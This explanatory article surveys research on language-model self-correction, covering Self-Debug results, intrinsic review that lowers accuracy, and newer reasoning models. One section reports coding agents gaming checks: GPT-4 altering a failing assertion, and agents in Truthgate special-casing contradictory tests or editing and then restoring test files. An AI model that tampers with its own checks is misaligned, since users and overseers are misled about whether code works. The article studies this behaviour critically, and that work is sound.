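In the 2023 NeurIPS talk, Chen said that self-correction depends on "valid external feedback", which is easiest to get for code because running the program produces it. The talk drew on two of Chen's papers from that year. In one, models used test results to repair their code. In the other, models reviewed their own reasoning without external feedback and usually made their answers worse.

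### Writing, running, explaining and repairing code

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model can repair its own code. After each run, the model reads the test results, explains in plain language what the code does, and compares this explanation with the task. If a test fails or the explanation doesn't match the task, the model writes a new version. This continues until the code passes or the model judges it correct, for at most ten rounds. Most successful repairs took three rounds or fewer. The models had no special training for this, only a few examples of debugging in the prompt.

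In one example, a model has to write a database query that lists customers with both an order on the road and an order already shipped. Its first query finds customers with either kind of order. The model's explanation of the query exposes the mismatch, so the model changes "or" to "and". But no single order can have two statuses, so the second query finds nobody. The third query searches for each status separately and keeps the names that appear in both lists.

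The researchers compared four kinds of feedback:

- simple feedback, a stock sentence that only tells the model whether the code is right or wrong;
- test results, including any error messages;
- a line-by-line explanation of the code;
- a trace, which goes through the steps the program would take on a given input.

The model writes the explanation and the trace itself, so neither is outside feedback. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. Where tests were run, the feedback in the last two rows includes the test results as well as the explanation or trace.

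| Feedback | code-davinci-002 writing Python, tests run | Same, tests not run | GPT-4 translating C++ to Python, tests run | Same, tests not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debugging | 61.4 | 61.4 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| Simple | 68.2 | 57.6 | 80.9 | 78.2 |
| Test results | 69.4 | – | 88.8 | – |
| Explanation | 69.8 | 64.4 | 90.4 | 78.0 |
| Trace | 70.8 | 66.2 | 89.5 | 78.4 |

GPT-4 gained 13 percentage points on the translation task with test results and an explanation, but only about one without running the tests. The largest gain without running code was about 5 points, for code-davinci-002 with a trace. When that model relied only on its own judgment of whether its code was right, it did worse than if it had kept its first version.

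The database task had no tests, but the model could see what its query returned. Explaining the query raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 81.3 to 84.1 per cent, and by 9 points on the hardest queries. GPT-4 improved only from 73.2 to 73.6 per cent, so the benefit of explanation alone may not extend to other models.

Self-debugging can also match a baseline that generates more than ten times as many programs. On the database task, repairing a single query was as accurate as choosing among 16. This comparison counts the initial programs but not the explanations and repairs that self-debugging also generates.

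Chen cautions on the slides that self-debugging "does not improve the fundamental coding capability of LLMs". It mostly fixes small mistakes, such as a missing condition in a query. A model that doesn't know how to solve a problem probably won't learn how from a failed test.

### Feedback that the model can edit

Being able to run code isn't enough for a model to correct itself reliably. In an example from Chen's talk, GPT-4 had a tool for running its code and still failed a simple programming problem. The code had to pass an assertion, a line that raises an error if the program's output differs from the expected output. On its third try, GPT-4 changed the assertion and stopped.

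The altered check no longer showed whether the program did what the user wanted. Feedback is "outside" only if the model can't change it. This matters more for a coding agent, which can often edit every file in a project, including the tests. Its user may see only a message that all tests passed.

*Truthgate* (2026) measured cheating by coding agents on impossible tasks, in which a test contradicts the task. One analysis compared 55 runs in which the agent cheated with 305 in which it didn't. The cheating agents typically read the test and wrote code that made an exception for the contradictory case. In 16 of the 55 runs, the agent wrote the exception into its first version, before running any test. In three runs across the paper's two studies, Claude Sonnet edited the test file, ran the tests and then restored the file. An honest agent can't pass an impossible task, so these numbers don't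 measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

Locking the test files would prevent edits, but agents often write the tests too. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23 per cent of code changes by agents added or modified test files, compared with 13 per cent of other changes. This is usually good practice rather than tampering, but model-written tests can be wrong. In an example from *ExeCRE* (2026), a correct solution passed all the official tests but failed one that a model had generated. An agent that trusted the generated test would have tried to fix working code. Feedback can also be text, such as a search result, which may contain distracting details or injected instructions. The word "valid" in Chen's statement is therefore important.

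### Reviewing an answer without help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The model answered a question, then went through up to two rounds of reviewing its answer and answering again. The questions came from GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts).

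Earlier studies had reported large gains from this kind of review, but they had used the true answer to decide when to stop, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the review with and without this use of the true answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Test | First answer | Review guided by the true answer | Review without help, two rounds |
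|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | – | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 36.5 |
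| Llama 2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | – | 36.5 |

The gains from using the true answer to guide corrections don't show that self-correction is useful, because anyone who already has that answer doesn't need the model. On a multiple-choice test, a model that is told its answer was wrong can also rule out that option and guess again.

Without outside feedback, the models couldn't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Part of the trouble was that the prompt told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which implied there were some. In one case, the model correctly calculated that a month's yogurt would cost $75, then reported a mistake in the calculation.

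The review did not help GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model, but the evidence of harm is weaker than for the other models. When the researchers simply asked it to verify its answer and explain, it lost half a point on each test after two rounds, which is one question out of 200.

Huang and colleagues also tested multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0 per cent on GSM8K after two rounds of debate, up from 76.7 per cent for a single answer. But the debate used nine responses, and self-consistency, which takes a simple vote among the answers, scored 88.2 per cent with the same number.

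Some other reported gains came from a poor first prompt. In one earlier study, the model had to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly state this requirement. The review then identified the missing concepts. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8 per cent of the concepts on its first attempt, and the review lowered that to 75.1 per cent.

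### When a review raises accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. When it reviews its answers, it corrects 4 of the 20 wrong ones but makes 6 of the 80 right ones wrong, which leaves it with 78 right. Its score falls even though it corrected 20 per cent of its wrong answers and changed only 7.5 per cent of its right ones, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

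More generally, let a be the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r. This is higher than a only if (1 − a)r > as, or

r / s > a / (1 − a)

At 80 per cent accuracy, the repair rate must be more than 4 times the spoil rate for accuracy to rise. In the example it was only 2.7 times. At 50 per cent accuracy, the repair rate only has to exceed the spoil rate, while at 95 per cent it must be more than 19 times as high. A more accurate model therefore has to be better at recognising its own right answers. With a complete and correct set of tests, the spoil rate is zero because the model leaves alone any program that passes, so every repair raises accuracy.

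### Choosing among answers and prompts

When no outside feedback is available, a model can still compare several of its own answers. In the January 2025 lecture, *Inference-Time Techniques for LLM Reasoning*, Chen said that consistency should be easier for a model to judge than correctness. Ordinary self-consistency needs answers that software can count, such as numbers. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, showed the model all its answers and asked it to pick the most consistent one. This method also works for summaries and other free-form text. On code, it did as well as a vote based on running the programs, without running them.

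Verifiers, which are models trained to score either a finished solution or each of its steps, can do better still. Scoring each step makes better use of additional samples. According to *Inference Time Techniques*, however, a verifier may not work on tasks unlike those it was trained on. An agent that does many kinds of work would therefore need evidence that its verifier is reliable on each kind.

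The lecture also covered how to divide a fixed amount of computation between independent parallel attempts and sequential ones, in which the model revises its last answer. The best mix depends on the task and on how well the model can correct itself. Easier problems tend to suit revision, while harder ones need both parallel attempts and revision.

A score can also serve as outside feedback. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), which Chen co-authored, one model proposes an instruction to put in a prompt, and a second model tries it on problems with known answers. The first model then receives the 20 best instructions so far, with their accuracy, and proposes another. The search for GSM8K started from "Let's solve the problem", with which Google's PaLM 2-L solved 60.8 per cent of the problems. The best instruction the search found roughly matched the 80.7 per cent that PaLM 2 had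 scored with worked examples.

Chen's slides also present this success as evidence of a weakness, because instructions that mean nearly the same thing "may have drastically different accuracies". A developer who tests an agent with one wording can't assume it will be as reliable with another.

### Models trained to check themselves

The main challenge to Chen's view comes from models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *AhaPro* (2026) gives the example of SCoRe, a method that uses this training to teach self-correction over several turns. Reasoning models also check their work within a single chain of thought, whereas Huang and colleagues tested a separate review after the answer. When the reward depends on known answers, the model still gets outside feedback, but during training rather than in use.

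Xinyun Chen co-authored some of the evidence for this challenge. *SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), whose first author is Jiefeng Chen of Google Cloud, combines parallel and sequential attempts. The model samples several answers, checks each one and revises those that fail its check. A majority vote then picks the final answer. The paper argues that earlier models were poor at self-correction and that newer ones are much better at it.

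Its results for revision alone partly support this. After two rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, improved from 77.1 to 90.1 per cent on planning trips and from 68.0 to 82.7 per cent on a set of reasoning puzzles. On MATH 500, a set of competition problems, it started at 94.8 per cent and lost 3.8 points in the first round. To improve from that starting point, the share of wrong answers it corrected would have had to be more than 18 times the share of right answers it spoiled. When it was tested separately on checking answers to the same problems, only 15 per cent of those it marked as wrong were actually wrong.

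So *SETS* revises the 2023 finding without overturning it. The word "yet" in the earlier paper's title had left room for better models. A trip plan also has explicit requirements, which the model can check one by one, as the *SETS* prompt instructed. In January 2025, the month *SETS* first appeared, Chen's lecture still taught that self-correction without outside feedback hurts reasoning.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five newer models review their own answers without outside feedback, and also found that the results depended on the task. The gains were largest on a logic task in which the model has to make a formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Solutions to this task are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on it rose from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent, and the model changed none of its right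 answers to wrong ones. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, it changed 12.75 per cent of all answers from wrong to right but 13.25 per cent from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly.

A model's score can rise even when it judges its answers poorly. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5 to 20 per cent, even though it changed nearly two-thirds of its right answers to wrong ones (8.5 of the original 13.5 points). It gained only because it had so many wrong answers to change. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare the review with self-consistency at equal compute, a comparison that debate had failed in 2023.

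The mistakes that stronger models still make may be harder for them to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors were in calculation, compared with 22 per cent for a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper suggests that more of the stronger model's errors lie in how it sets up the problem, which rechecking is less likely to fix. The stronger model would then correct a smaller share of its errors, while its higher accuracy means it must correct a larger share for self-correction to improve its results.

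Outside feedback still helps reasoning models. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave four models error messages and details of failed tests on 32 hard programming problems. All four improved, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, made the steadiest progress. The baseline was a single attempt, so some of the improvement may have come from extra tries.

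Much of the work people might give an agent has no test to check it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how the research group Epoch AI tries models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the latest round met that standard. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. This wasn't a controlled test of self-correction, but a model with that preference is poorly placed to decide whether its own draft needs more work.
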